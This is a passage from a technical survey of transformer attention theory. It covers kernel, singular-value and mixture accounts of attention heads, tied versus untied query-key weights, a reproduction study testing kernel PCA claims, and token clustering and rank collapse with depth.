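Random steps partly cancel, so if L layers each add a random step of size 1/L, the total movement of a token is only about 1/√L, which shrinks toward zero as the network gets deeper. Fedorov and colleagues therefore scale each step by 1/√L, which keeps the total movement from vanishing or growing without limit. As L grows, the layers approach a stochastic differential equation, in which a random term drives the motion. All tokens share the same randomness because the same value matrix acts on each of them.

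For two tokens with W_QᵀW_K equal to the identity, they prove that there are only two final arrangements. The tokens meet or end up at opposite points of the sphere. Meeting always has a positive probability, while the opposite arrangement is possible only if

cosh(2β) > d − 2.

This requires β above 0.66 in four dimensions and above 3.5 in 512 dimensions. If the value matrix is the identity in every layer, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting position, whatever β is.

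Training adds structure that layers share, so Fedorov and colleagues also study a mixture of the two cases. The value matrix is the identity plus noise, where the noise is a random multiple of the identity that has strength ε and varies between layers. With unnormalized attention, two tokens almost surely meet if ε² < 2e^(−β) and almost surely end up opposite each other if ε² > 2e^(−β). The threshold for ε is 0.86 at β = 1 but only 0.0095 at β = 10, so a little noise can reverse the outcome when β is large.

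In simulations of 40,000 pairs of tokens per setting, with fully random value matrices in 4 to 10 dimensions, opposite pairs began to appear close to the predicted β. Opposite pairs also appeared and lasted in simulations with more than two tokens, but there is no proof for that case. The simulations showed no sign of metastable states, and at larger β the tokens settled much faster than under the deterministic equation. The long-lived clusters in the basic model may therefore depend on layers having similar weights, which they don't have in a standard transformer before training.

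## Whether the accounts of a single layer contradict one another

The maximum-margin result describes training and the differential equation describes depth, so both are compatible with any account of a single layer. The table compares the four single-layer accounts in the forms closest to ordinary softmax attention.

| Account | What the values stand for | What it assumes | What it leaves free |
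|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | Known numbers at the keys | Nonnegative scores with a positive sum | The kernel and the values |
| Support vector regression | Coefficients of a fitted function, each divided by its key's row total | A positive definite kernel, a target at every key, no bias, no limit on the coefficients | The targets, and through them the values |
| Singular value decomposition | Right singular vectors of the attention matrix | Values and outputs that satisfy Lanczos's equations | The attention weights |
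| Gaussian mixture | The average information that each source supplies | One variance for all sources, priors that grow with key length | The values |

All four accounts lead to the sum Σ_j A_ij v_j. The singular value account does so for arbitrary values only if its condition on them is dropped, while the regression account works for any values because suitable targets always exist. So a head computing the softmax formula is not evidence for one account over another. In these loose forms the accounts are also compatible, since the same number can be an observation, a rescaled coefficient and an average payload.

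The accounts conflict when they are used to determine what the values should be. If the three keys in the running example have the labels 1, 0 and −1, a smoother gives token 1 an output of −0.42, as does a mixture whose sources supply the labels. The regression that fits the labels exactly gives 1, because query 1 coincides with key 1. The singular value account does not use the labels, and its first value column gives 0.48. The section "Whether trained value vectors match the predictions" covers the experiments on this point.

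### The dispute over asymmetry

Chen and colleagues object that earlier kernel accounts rely on theory for symmetric kernels, whereas attention from token i to token j differs from attention from j to i. In the example, the exponentiated score is 7.39 when token 1 supplies the query and token 3 the key, and 0.37 when the roles are swapped. The exponentiated score is also not positive definite, because with coefficients 1, 0 and −1 on the three tokens, the sum Σ c_i c_j K_ij is negative (2.72 − 7.39 − 0.37 + 0.14 = −4.90).

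Averaging the table with its transpose would make it symmetric, but Tao, Tonin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Nonlinear SVD with Asymmetric Kernels* that this can discard information. Here it would replace both 7.39 and 0.37 with 3.88.

Two years before Chen and colleagues' paper, Wright and Gonzalez (2021) developed a kernel theory of attention that does not need symmetry, in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*. Standard kernel theory places the feature vectors of both points in one Hilbert space, which has an inner product. Wright and Gonzalez instead use two Banach spaces, which have a notion of length but need no inner product. One space is for the tokens that supply queries and the other is for the tokens that supply keys, and a separate rule combines an element of each into a number.

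Their two feature maps apply the same infinite series to different vectors, W_Q x and W_K x, so the asymmetry comes only from the matrices. As a function of two vectors in the query–key space, exp(q·k/√D) is symmetric, because q·k = k·q, and positive definite, because it has a feature map. Wright and Gonzalez note that the symmetric version is a known reproducing kernel from quantum mechanics.

The three queries and three keys in the example are six points in the plane. Their 6 × 6 Gram matrix is symmetric and positive definite in the sense defined earlier. The exponentiated attention scores form the off-diagonal block that pairs queries with keys, and that block need not be symmetric.

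Whether Chen and colleagues' objection applies therefore depends on what an account treats as its data points. The basic regression account uses only the keys as data points, so it needs only the symmetric kernel. Teo and Nguyen give a similar reply for kernel principal component analysis, whose axes also come only from the keys. The objection applies to derivations that use the tokens as data points, such as the regression with a residual connection and the simpler Gaussian process derivation.

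Asymmetry still makes the regression less natural. The regression's targets are outputs at the keys, but a head computes outputs only at the queries. With W_Q = W_K, each token's query equals its key, so each output would be a fitted value at a data point. With separate matrices, the head may never evaluate the function at the points where it is meant to fit the targets.

The Banach space theory has a similar difficulty. Wright and Gonzalez's version of the representer theorem applies to problems with a target score for every pair of tokens, but a transformer has no such targets. They also prove that the dot product of two small neural networks' outputs can approximate any continuous score function, given enough dimensions. In an attention head, the query and key are linear functions of the token vectors, so this flexibility has to come from earlier layers.

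### The asymmetry that row normalization adds

Even with W_Q = W_K, the attention matrix is not symmetric, because softmax divides each row by its own total. If the example's queries equal its keys, tokens 1 and 3 have an exponentiated score of 7.39 in both directions. The row totals are 11.1 for token 1 and 63.0 for token 3, so token 1's weight on token 3 is 0.665 and token 3's weight on token 1 is 0.117.

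Rescaling the weights removes this asymmetry. If d_i is the sum of row i of K, then A_ij = K_ij/d_i, and multiplying each weight by √(d_i/d_j) gives K_ij/√(d_i d_j), which is symmetric. The rescaling does not change the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, so with tied query and key matrices they are real and nonnegative.

The attention weights alone are enough to distinguish the two kinds of asymmetry. The test compares the products A_12 A_23 A_31 and A_13 A_32 A_21, which go around three tokens in opposite directions. Each product contains one weight from each row, so the row totals cancel in their ratio. With tied matrices the products are equal. In the original example, which has separate queries and keys, they are 0.0047 and 0.094, a ratio of e³ ≈ 20. A causal mask makes both products zero, so the test works only without one.

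The accounts handle normalization differently. Teo and Nguyen divide the kernel by the row totals of both points, which keeps it symmetric, and absorb the key's total into the value. Chen and colleagues can include the row total in the query's feature map. Wright and Gonzalez leave out the normalization, so their kernel describes the exponentiated scores rather than the attention weights.

### What a tied head cannot do

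Tying W_Q to W_K makes the score between tokens i and j equal to k_i·k_j/√D, which is symmetric in i and j and at most |k_i||k_j|/√D. A token can therefore give another token more weight than itself only if the other token's key is longer. With tied matrices, two tokens can never both give each other more weight than they give themselves. In the example, however, token 1 gives 0.665 to token 3 and 0.245 to itself, while token 3 gives 0.245 to token 1 and 0.090 to itself.

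A tied head also cannot give a token a negative score with itself, whereas token 3 scores −2 with its own key. In a model with a causal mask, tying gives two token vectors the same score whichever comes first, unless position information distinguishes the two orders.

### Tied and untied matrices in trained models

Tsai and colleagues found that a shared matrix lowered translation scores by at most 0.3 BLEU. The drop was larger in several other experiments. Teo and Nguyen report results for both kinds of head in ViT-tiny, a small image classifier. Courtois, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models*, trained tied and untied versions of BERT. Nyshadham and Polisetty (2026), in *NoiseFormer*, did the same with a model the size of GPT-2 small. The last two papers score their models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding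 tasks.

| Model and test | Untied | Tied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny, ImageNet accuracy | 72.18% | 70.44% | Teo and Nguyen |
| BERT-small, average GLUE score | 72.72 | 69.61 | Courtois and colleagues |
| BERT-base, average GLUE score | 78.74 | 74.82 | Courtois and colleagues |
| GPT-2 size, average of five GLUE tasks | 68.32 | 66.56 | Nyshadham and Polisetty |

The vision comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Teo and Nguyen average their results over five training runs, but the two accuracies come from different experiments, and they give the size and training recipe only for the tied model. If the models are otherwise identical, the untied one has 12 extra 192 × 192 matrices, or about 8.5% more parameters, which could explain part of the 1.7-point gap.

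A second result for the untied model, 72.11%, suggests that the gap is larger than the variation between experiments. The tied model also did worse on artistic renditions of the images (28.98% against 32.41%) and on images chosen to be difficult (6.51% against 7.65%).

Courtois and colleagues provide the best evidence that the restriction itself matters, because they trained their models under the same conditions. They also trained a version that keeps the shared matrix L but places a learned 64 × 64 matrix S between the two projected tokens, so the attention score becomes (Lx)ᵀS(Ly). This adds 0.6% to the parameters of the tied BERT-base and raises its benchmark score from 74.82 to 79.36, slightly above the untied model. The tied model's smaller number of parameters therefore cannot explain its deficit.

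Tying lowered scores most on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, by about 9 points, and by only 1.4 points on judging whether a film review is positive. Judging grammar probably depends more on directed relations between words. Courtois and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds but report a single pretraining run for each model.

The GPT-2 result is weaker because the untied model trained for 300,000 steps and the tied one for 100,000. The tied model did better on two of the five tasks. Nyshadham and Polisetty also added random noise with a learned mean and spread to the tied model's scores, which raised the average to 67.34. Noise breaks the symmetry but carries no information about the tokens, so a difference of this size may have little to do with direction.

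The matrix S removes the requirements that scores be symmetric and that self-scores be nonnegative. Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2024), in *Does Self-Attention Need Separate Weights in Transformers?*, tested a design that removes only the nonnegativity requirement. It computes queries, keys and values from one shared matrix and scales each entry by learned factors. The scores stay symmetric, but self-scores can be negative when the product of the query and key factors is negative.

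Their BERT model averaged 79.92 on GLUE, against 79.97 for the standard model. If a controlled test confirmed this, positive definiteness, rather than symmetry, would be the restriction that lowers performance. But most of the comparison figures are identical to those of Courtois and colleagues, who pretrained on different text.

*W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2025) removes W_Q instead of tying it. Each of the model's 12 heads uses a different block of 64 entries of the token vector as its query. On next-word prediction, this 117-million-parameter model and a standard 124-million-parameter model both reached a validation loss of 2.944. Standard models cut to about the same size by other means reached 2.955 and 2.956.

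These scores are still asymmetric, because the key passes through W_K and the query does not. The result therefore suggests that a head can work without a learned query matrix, but not that attention can work without asymmetry. Each model had one training run, and the reduced model used a higher, specially chosen learning rate.

### Key lengths depend on the choice of coordinates

The kernel and mixture accounts interpret a long key as raising its token's weight for every query. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix, and its keys by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves every score unchanged. This complicates the interpretation, because the key lengths can change while the head's outputs stay the same for every input.

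One such change in the example is to double the first entry of each query and halve the first entry of each key. The keys become (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and query 1 becomes (2, 0).

| Quantity | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of token 1 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 |
| Key closest to query 1 | Key 1 | Key 3 |
| Mixture priors | 0.154, 0.154, 0.691 | 0.256, 0.372, 0.372 |
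| Plain Gaussian output for token 1 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Regression targets at the keys | −0.42, 0, −0.75 | −0.09, 0, −0.20 |
| First right singular vector | 0.39, 0.79, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.79, 0.48 |

In the original coordinates, query 1 gives token 3 the most weight because token 3 has a large prior, even though key 1 is closer. In the new coordinates, key 3 is the closest. The head is the same in both, so neither explanation is a fact about its behavior. The change of coordinates also alters the regression's targets and the Gram matrix of the keys, from which Teo and Nguyen derive their predicted values. It does not affect the singular value account, which uses only the attention matrix.

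Sometimes a change of coordinates can make all the keys equally long. If a sequence's keys are linearly independent, which requires no more tokens than a key has entries, one can map them to perpendicular unit vectors. After this change, the head is exactly a plain Gaussian smoother for that sequence, or a mixture with equal priors. No such change exists in the example, because keys 1 and 3 point the same way and have different lengths. A trained head would also need the same change to work for every sequence.

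Karbevski and Mijoski point out that weight decay may determine which of the equivalent pairs of W_Q and W_K a model learns, because it favors pairs with a smaller sum of squared entries. If both matrices have full rank, the pair with the smallest sum is unique up to a rotation, and rotations preserve length. Key lengths measured in a trained model therefore depend on the optimizer as well as on what the head computes.

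### Whether real models use the length factor

Training models without the length factor tests it indirectly. Wright and Gonzalez trained transformers with an exponential kernel and with a Gaussian kernel, which lacks this factor, using five random seeds for each.

| Task | Exponential kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 30.41 ± 0.03 | 30.32 ± 0.22 |
| English–French translation (BLEU) | 35.11 ± 0.08 | 35.57 ± 0.20 |
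| Film reviews, two classes (accuracy, %) | 76.70 ± 0.36 | 74.24 ± 0.39 |
| Film reviews, five classes (accuracy, %) | 39.44 ± 0.47 | 39.04 ± 0.62 |

The Gaussian kernel was about as good on the smaller translation task and slightly better on the larger one, as in Tsai and colleagues' tests. It was clearly worse only on the two-class reviews, which are a poor guide to which kernel is better. A kernel that gives more weight to more distant keys scored 76.78% on them but lost about 7 to 11 BLEU on translation. Models trained without the length factor can therefore mostly do without it, but the results do not show how much a standard model uses it.

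Many recent models, including open-weight models such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, remove most of the variation in key length with query–key normalization, which rescales each query and key before the dot product. A common version divides each key by the root mean square of its entries, which gives every key the length √D, and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. In the example, this makes keys 1 and 3 identical. Normalization without the learned scales changes the output for token 1 from −0.42 to 0.

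The learned scales make the keys' lengths unequal again, because a key that is large in entries with a large scale ends up longer. But if the model does nothing else to the queries and keys, moving the key's scales to the query leaves every score unchanged and gives all keys the length √D, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The Gaussian smoother without a length factor and the mixture with equal priors are then exact descriptions of the head.

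Rotary position embeddings, which these three models also use, rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. They prevent this step unless the two entries of each pair have the same scale, because only then can the scales move past the rotation. Otherwise the equal-prior reading is approximate, and the error can be large. With 64 entries per key and scales between 0.9 and 1.1, one prior can be up to e^1.6, or about 5, times another. The ratio reaches this maximum when one key is concentrated in the entries with the largest scale and the other in those with the smallest.

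## Whether trained value vectors match the predictions

The kernel principal component analysis and singular value decomposition accounts each require particular value vectors, while the regression account accepts any. Researchers can compare the required vectors with the vectors W_V x_j in a trained model.

### Kernel principal component analysis

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from N points and computes their covariance matrix C. It then solves Cu = λu, where each eigenvector u is a principal component and λ is the variance along it. A point's score on that component is its dot product with u.

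The kernel version does the same with feature vectors. If these are infinitely long, no computer can store C, but Cu is an average of the centered feature vectors, each multiplied by its own score. Since Cu = λu, every component with positive variance is a combination of the centered feature vectors, u = Σ_j a_j φ̃(k_j), with one coefficient per data point. Substituting this into Cu = λu gives

K̃a = Nλa,

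where K̃ is the Gram matrix of the centered feature vectors. The problem now involves only an N × N table.

### The values that the account requires

Teo and Nguyen use the keys of one sequence as the data points. Their feature map is φ(x) = Φ(x)/g(x), where Φ belongs to the exponential kernel and g(x) = Σ_m exp(x·k_m/√D) is the row total. For a query q_i, the product φ(q_i)·φ(k_j) therefore equals A_ij/g(k_j). Projecting the query onto a component gives

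φ(q_i)·u = Σ_j A_ij (a_j − ā)/g(k_j),

where ā is the average coefficient. This is the attention formula with the values

v_j = (a_j − ā)/g(k_j).

Each of the 64 output columns of a typical head would hold the scores on a different component. The centered keys of N tokens have at most N − 1 components with positive variance, so the sequence needs at least 65 tokens.

K̃ maps the all-ones vector to zero, and its eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the coefficients of any component with positive variance sum to zero. Then ā = 0, and the formula simplifies further to v_j = a_j/g(k_j).

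The three example keys have two such components, with eigenvalues of K̃ of 0.077 and 0.0067. The table scales each u to length 1.

| Key | Row total | Required values, component 1 | Required values, component 2 | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 11.1 | −0.11 | 0.82 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 4.7 | 0.62 | −0.20 | 0 |
| (2,0) | 63.0 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −1 |

The example's values have a cosine similarity of −0.09 with the first column and 0.79 with the second. This head is untrained, so the 0.79 is a coincidence, which is easy to get with only three tokens.

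### The evidence from ViT-tiny

Teo and Nguyen argue that training brings W_V x_j to these values, but leave a proof to future work. They offer three pieces of evidence from ViT-tiny, which has 12 layers and three heads per layer.

The first is a projection loss. PCA minimizes the average squared distance between points and their projections, so they tracked the quantity

J = (1/N) Σ_i (|φ(q_i)|² − |h_i|²),

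averaged over heads and layers, and found that it fell during training.

This is weak evidence. The formula equals the squared distance only if the outputs h_i are projections onto orthogonal unit vectors, which is the claim under test. For query 1 in the example, |φ(q)|² is 0.022 and the squared output is 0.177, so the formula gives −0.15, but a squared distance can't be negative. The actual squared distance is 0.21 if the output is taken as the score on the first component. Also, PCA on the keys minimizes the error for the keys, but J measures the error for the queries.

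As a second test, Teo and Nguyen checked whether the coefficients a form an eigenvector of K̃. They worked backward from the trained values to a, multiplied it by K̃ and divided each entry of the result by N times the matching entry of a. For an eigenvector, all N ratios are equal. The differences between the ratios were close to zero in every layer. For comparison, they reported that the eigenvalues averaged 40.07, with a median of 17.73, a minimum of 4.65 and a maximum of 648.46.

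Their third argument comes from Scaled Attention, a variant that subtracts a correction from the values, as the term with ā does. One version reached 73.02% accuracy on ImageNet, against 72.18% for the standard model. But if ordinary values met the kernel PCA condition, the exact correction would be zero and could not improve accuracy. The trained versions also replace the exact correction with learned parameters, so the gain doesn't test the formula.

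### Why the eigenvector check passes too easily

To recover a from the values, Teo and Nguyen use the inverse of I − 1_N, where 1_N is the N × N matrix with 1/N in every entry. Multiplying a column by I − 1_N subtracts the column's mean, which turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into (−1, 0, 1), so I − 1_N has no inverse.

Rounding errors can hide the problem by making the matrix appear barely invertible, so that inverting it gives an enormous result. Suppose rounding turns its zero eigenvalue into one millionth. For the example's values, the three recovered coefficients are then all about −17.3 million. Multiplying by K̃ cancels their shared part, and dividing the small remainder by 17.3 million gives three ratios within 0.00000004 of zero. The ratios look constant, although the values 1, 0 and −1 violate the kernel PCA condition. If the original code inverted the matrix numerically, almost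 any values would have passed.

The inverse is also unnecessary. Since ā is zero for every component that matters, the candidate coefficients are a_j = g(k_j) v_j. In the example they are 11.1, 0 and −63.0, and multiplying by K̃ gives −0.43, 1.60 and −1.17. The second entry changes from zero to the largest of the three, so this column is clearly not an eigenvector.

The reported eigenvalues cannot belong to K̃ as the paper defines it. Before centering, the diagonal entry for key j is exp(|k_j|²/√D)/g(k_j)². The row total g(k_j) includes the term exp(|k_j|²/√D), which is at least 1, so the entry is at most 1. ViT-tiny has 197 tokens, so the diagonal entries sum to at most 197, and centering can only lower that sum. The eigenvalues are nonnegative and have the same sum as the diagonal, so the largest 64 average at most 3.1, which is below the reported minimum of 4.65.

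### The reproduction

Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, avoided the inverse by calculating the values that kernel PCA requires and comparing them with each head's actual values. For each head and image, they computed the Gram matrix from the trained keys, centered it and used its leading eigenvectors to calculate the required values.

The experiment used ten pretrained vision models, four versions of ViT and six of the related DeiT, on 100 random ImageNet images. The models have 1,140 heads in total, which gives 114,000 comparisons. The strictest test required every entry of the two tables to agree to within about 0.001, and no comparison passed.

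That test would probably fail even if the account were right. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, and nothing fixes the order of the columns in a trained head. Sarıtaş and Yıldız acknowledge that the test may be too strict, and they also used four measures of similarity:

- Direct cosine similarity compares each value column with the predicted column in the same position, ignoring length.
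- Optimal cosine similarity first pairs the columns one to one in the way that gives the best total match.
- Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares how similar each pair of tokens is under the two sets of values. It is 1 if one set is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, so the order and signs of the columns do not matter. For single columns it equals the squared correlation.
- Kernel CKA does the same with a nonlinear measure of the similarity between tokens.

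They repeated the comparison on nine language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM, using text from Wikipedia.

| Measure | Ten vision models | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine similarity | 0.09–0.15 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Optimal cosine similarity | 0.29–0.32 | 0.21–0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05–0.11 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.25–0.32 | 0.28–0.45 |

The abstract gives upper limits of 0.32, 0.11 and 0.32 for the last three measures, but these hold only for the vision models. The language model MiniLM reached an optimal cosine similarity of 0.57. All nine language models read the whole text at once, so the tests do not cover models with a causal mask, in which each query has its own set of keys and therefore its own principal components.

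Sarıtaş and Yıldız also trained ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny to examine the projection loss. They reproduced the original numbers with Teo and Nguyen's code, but found that the published curve shows the logarithm of the loss, which Teo and Nguyen had not stated. A missing scaling factor had also inflated |φ(q)|² to values of e³⁵, or about 10¹⁵, after 300 epochs of training.

With the scaling corrected, |φ(q)|² was about 0.001 and the squared outputs were thousands of times larger. The loss fell mainly because the outputs shrank. A projection cannot be longer than the original vector, so these outputs are not projections onto principal components. They could still be proportional to projections, since the matrix that combines the heads can compensate for a constant factor, but the similarity scores, which don't depend on length, are also low.

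The eigenvalues did not match either. For ViT-Tiny they averaged 0.000037, about a millionth of the reported 40.07, and the largest average for any of the ten models was 0.000067. Values this small are plausible because, if all the scores were close to zero, each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix would be about 1/197², or 0.000026.

Tiny eigenvalues also make the constant-ratio check uninformative, because the ratios for almost any vector are then tiny, and so are the differences between them. Sarıtaş and Yıldız showed this by adding random noise to the true eigenvectors. The ratios for the noisy vectors still differed by only about 10⁻⁷, which looks like zero on a plot, compared with about 10⁻¹¹ for the true eigenvectors. Dividing the differences by the size of the ratios made it obvious that the noisy vectors failed the check.

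### How much the low scores rule out

The reproduction gives no random baseline for the similarity scores. A baseline is needed to assess the weaker claim that the trained values partly agree with the kernel PCA values, but not the claim that training makes them converge, since the scores should then be close to 1.

Tables of independent random numbers with 197 rows and 64 columns give a rough baseline. Two random columns typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.07. Pairing the columns optimally raises the average to roughly 0.15, and the best single pair reaches about 0.25. Linear CKA is about 64/(197 + 64) ≈ 0.25, which is higher than all the measured values. Real value columns are correlated, which lowers the chance level for linear CKA and raises it for the cosines. A better baseline would compare a head's values with the kernel PCA values for a different image.

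The cosine scores are also hard to interpret because they appear as maxima in the tables but as averages in the abstract. For independent columns, an average of 0.3 would be about twice the average expected by chance, but a maximum of 0.3 would be only slightly above the maximum expected by chance.

Sarıtaş and Yıldız list three limitations:

- They used the difference in squared lengths as a stand-in for the full projection loss, because they did not know which output column belonged to which component and could not try every assignment.
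- They standardized the keys before computing eigenvalues, to avoid numerical instability.
- They could not estimate the eigenvectors from the trained values because of the matrix that has no inverse.

They describe the effect of standardizing the keys as negligible, but without it the largest eigenvalue of DeiT-Small was more than four times as high. Even then the eigenvalue was only 0.0013, so the conflict with the original figures remains.

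The test is also limited because neither the values nor the keys have unique coordinates. The matrix that combines the heads can undo any invertible mixing of a head's value columns, so a head could compute the right components in a mixed form. Linear CKA allows for rotations but not for other mixtures. Changing the query and key coordinates also alters the kernel PCA values without changing the head's behavior, as "Whether the accounts of a single layer contradict one another" explains. The reproduction therefore tests the coordinates that training happened to produce, which are also the ones Teo and Nguyen make their claim about.

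Teo and Nguyen do not appear to have published a reply, and the October 2024 revision of their paper predates the reproduction. *Rethinking PCA Through Duality* (Quan, Suykens and Patrinos, 2025) still cites the connection as the motivation for new formulations of PCA. The identity still holds, since a head with the required values does project its queries onto principal components.

### Why a fixed value matrix is unlikely to produce eigenvectors

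The low scores are not surprising, because the kernel PCA values, like those of an exact regression on labels, depend on the whole sequence. If the example contained only the first two tokens, the ratio of their required values would be −1. With the third token, the ratio is −0.18 for the first component and −4.0 for the second. In the first layer, adding a third token does not change the vectors of the first two, so no W_V can produce the required values for both sequences.

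Earlier layers would have to compute the relevant part of an eigenvector and write it into each token for later layers to produce the required values.

The account is most plausible for long sequences. If every sequence had many tokens from the same distribution, the coefficients of each component would approach a fixed function of the key, up to scale and sign, and training could approximate that one function for all sequences. Images with 197 tokens are closer to this case than short texts are, but linear CKA was low for them too. Training also does not directly optimize for the predicted values, because the loss rewards correct classifications and has no term for the variance of the keys.

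### Values as right singular vectors

The singular value account instead predicts that the value columns are right singular vectors of the attention matrix. Sarıtaş and Yıldız point out that Chen and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces this alignment. Chen and colleagues expect it only when training includes the penalty from Primal-Attention, and "Attention as singular value decomposition" explains that a small penalty does not guarantee it.

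The failure of the kernel PCA prediction is little evidence against the singular vector prediction. Without a causal mask, every entry of an attention matrix is positive, so the entries of its first right singular vector all have the same sign. Kernel PCA requires the values to sum to zero when weighted by the row totals, which are positive, so the values must have mixed signs. A value column that matches the first singular vector therefore cannot also satisfy the kernel PCA prediction.

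A direct test on standard attention would need only the attention matrix A and the matrix of values V for each head and sequence. A column v of V is a right singular vector of A exactly when AᵀAv is a multiple of v, so one measure is the cosine similarity between AᵀAv and v. It is 1 for a singular vector and 0.50 for the example's values. The test needs a baseline because this measure is never negative, so its chance level is above zero.

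Testing columns one by one would again ignore that the head may mix them. A second measure allows for mixing by computing the share of V's squared length that lies along the 64 strongest right singular vectors. With 197 tokens, this share would be about 32% for random values. In the example, the two strongest directions contain 27%, well below the 67% expected by chance. The sequences must be much longer than 64 tokens, because in a shorter one the 64 directions cover the whole space and every set of values scores 100%.

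Useful baselines would be the values from another sequence of the same length and those from an untrained model. Repeating the measurement at several points in training would show whether the alignment grows.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sarıtaş and Yıldız report such a test. The singular values that Chen and colleagues measured in DeiT-Small depend only on A, not on V. Running the same test on a trained Primal-Attention layer, using the coefficients that act as values there, would show whether the penalty produces singular vectors in practice.

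## Whether tokens cluster in trained transformers

If the differential equation describes real models, a text's token vectors should become more similar from layer to layer. They should form groups that last for many layers. With enough layers, these groups should merge, and in the simplest version of the equation they merge into one. Geshkovski and colleagues tested this on ALBERT and found that more pairs of tokens had a similarity near 1 as depth increased. But they used only one Wikipedia paragraph, ALBERT is unusual in sharing its weights across layers, and measurements on other models are mixed.

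### Attention without residual connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that token vectors quickly converge to the same vector in a network of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank 1.

The speed comes from the softmax. Write token i as x + r_i, where x is the part that all tokens share and r_i is a small deviation, and let W = W_QᵀW_K/√D. The score between tokens i and j is

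xᵀWx + r_iᵀWx + xᵀWr_j + r_iᵀWr_j.

The first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. The term xᵀWr_j is the same for every query, so on its own it would give all queries the same weights. Only r_iᵀWr_j makes the weights of two queries differ, and it is proportional to the square of the deviations. The output is W_V(x + Σ_j A_ij r_j), so the difference between two outputs is roughly the difference in their weights times the deviations. Each layer therefore cubes the deviations, up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1, deviations of 0.1 become 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two.

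Dong and colleagues prove that deviations with initial size r have size at most c^((3^L − 1)/2) r^(3^L) after L layers, where c grows with the number of heads and the size of the weights. The bound guarantees collapse only if c is below 1 and the deviations start small, but collapse was much more widespread in their experiments.

The table shows how a residual connection affects two tokens that start at a right angle. In this example, β is 1, all matrices are the identity, and each layer ends by rescaling the vectors to length 1.

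| Layers | Angle with attention alone | Angle with a residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 49.6° | 72.3° |
| 2 | 9.2° | 52.0° |
| 3 | 0.06° | 32.4° |
| 4 | 0.00000002° | 17.8° |

With a residual connection and an identity value matrix, tokens attract each other, and each layer roughly halves the angle between them once they are close. They still collapse, but more slowly than without the residual connection. Dong and colleagues prove only that residual connections can prevent collapse for some weights. For example, if the value matrix W_V is zero, attention adds nothing and the tokens keep their differences. Feed-forward blocks can slow the collapse by stretching the differences between tokens.

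"Attention Is Not All You Need: Pure Attention Loses Rank Doubly Exponentially with Depth" reports tests on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Without residual connections, the tokens collapsed quickly both before and after training. Feed-forward blocks alone did not help prevent this, but the models had been trained with residual connections, so removing them gave the blocks inputs unlike those in training.

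### Networks with random weights

Collapse matters most at the start of training, because the gradients for W_Q and W_K vanish when all tokens are the same. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that earlier researchers found token similarities near 1 after 12 layers in randomly initialized transformers. Either dropout or scaling down the output of each block prevents this.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculate the similarity for long sequences. They give the attention scores a standard deviation of β√(log T), where T is the number of tokens and β measures the scale of the initial query and key weights. For normalized tokens with an average cosine similarity of ρ, attention changes abruptly at

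β_c = √(2/(1 − ρ)).

Below this threshold, attention is nearly uniform, so every token receives the same average and the outputs are parallel. Above it, each token attends to a few tokens that the random weights happen to favor. Giorlandino and Goldt call this second regime entropy collapse, and residual connections cannot fix it. For 1,024 unrelated tokens, the threshold corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3.7. In practice the change is gradual and begins at about half the threshold.

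Training therefore needs small initial scores and a strong enough residual connection. Suppose a layer adds its attention output to α times the token. Below the threshold, if the value matrix preserves lengths on average, their formulas imply that each attention step multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by 1 + 1/α². Ignoring feed-forward blocks, a similarity of ρ = 0.1 grows to 0.99 after ten layers when α = 1. When α = 3, it reaches only 0.24 after ten layers but 0.98 after 60, so a deeper network needs a larger α.

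Giorlandino and Goldt tested the theory on a 60-layer BERT-style model and a dataset of short stories. The measured similarities at initialization closely matched the predictions, and models that started in either kind of collapse failed to train. With a causal mask, early tokens see too little context to collapse, so the theory applies only to later tokens in long sequences.

Fedorov and colleagues found that two tokens can end up at opposite points, but only when β is large relative to the dimension, so their result is compatible with this.

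### What a similarity score measures

Most studies of trained models report the average cosine similarity between token vectors, which can be high even when tokens remain easy to distinguish. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), changes the similarity to −1. In a head whose queries and keys contain only the second entry, the first token would attend to itself with weight 0.88 and to the other token with weight 0.12.

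*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that attention weights become nearly uniform as tokens become parallel. This is true in the limit if the tokens also have the same length, but the weights can still be far from uniform at a similarity of 0.98. Parallel tokens of different lengths can get very different weights, as keys 1 and 3 do in the running example.

The average similarity also doesn't show whether tokens form groups. Two tight groups of equal size at a right angle have an average similarity of about 0.5, and so does a set of tokens in which every pair is 60 degrees apart. A histogram of the pairwise similarities distinguishes them, because the two groups produce peaks at 0 and 1 while the other set produces a single peak at 0.5.

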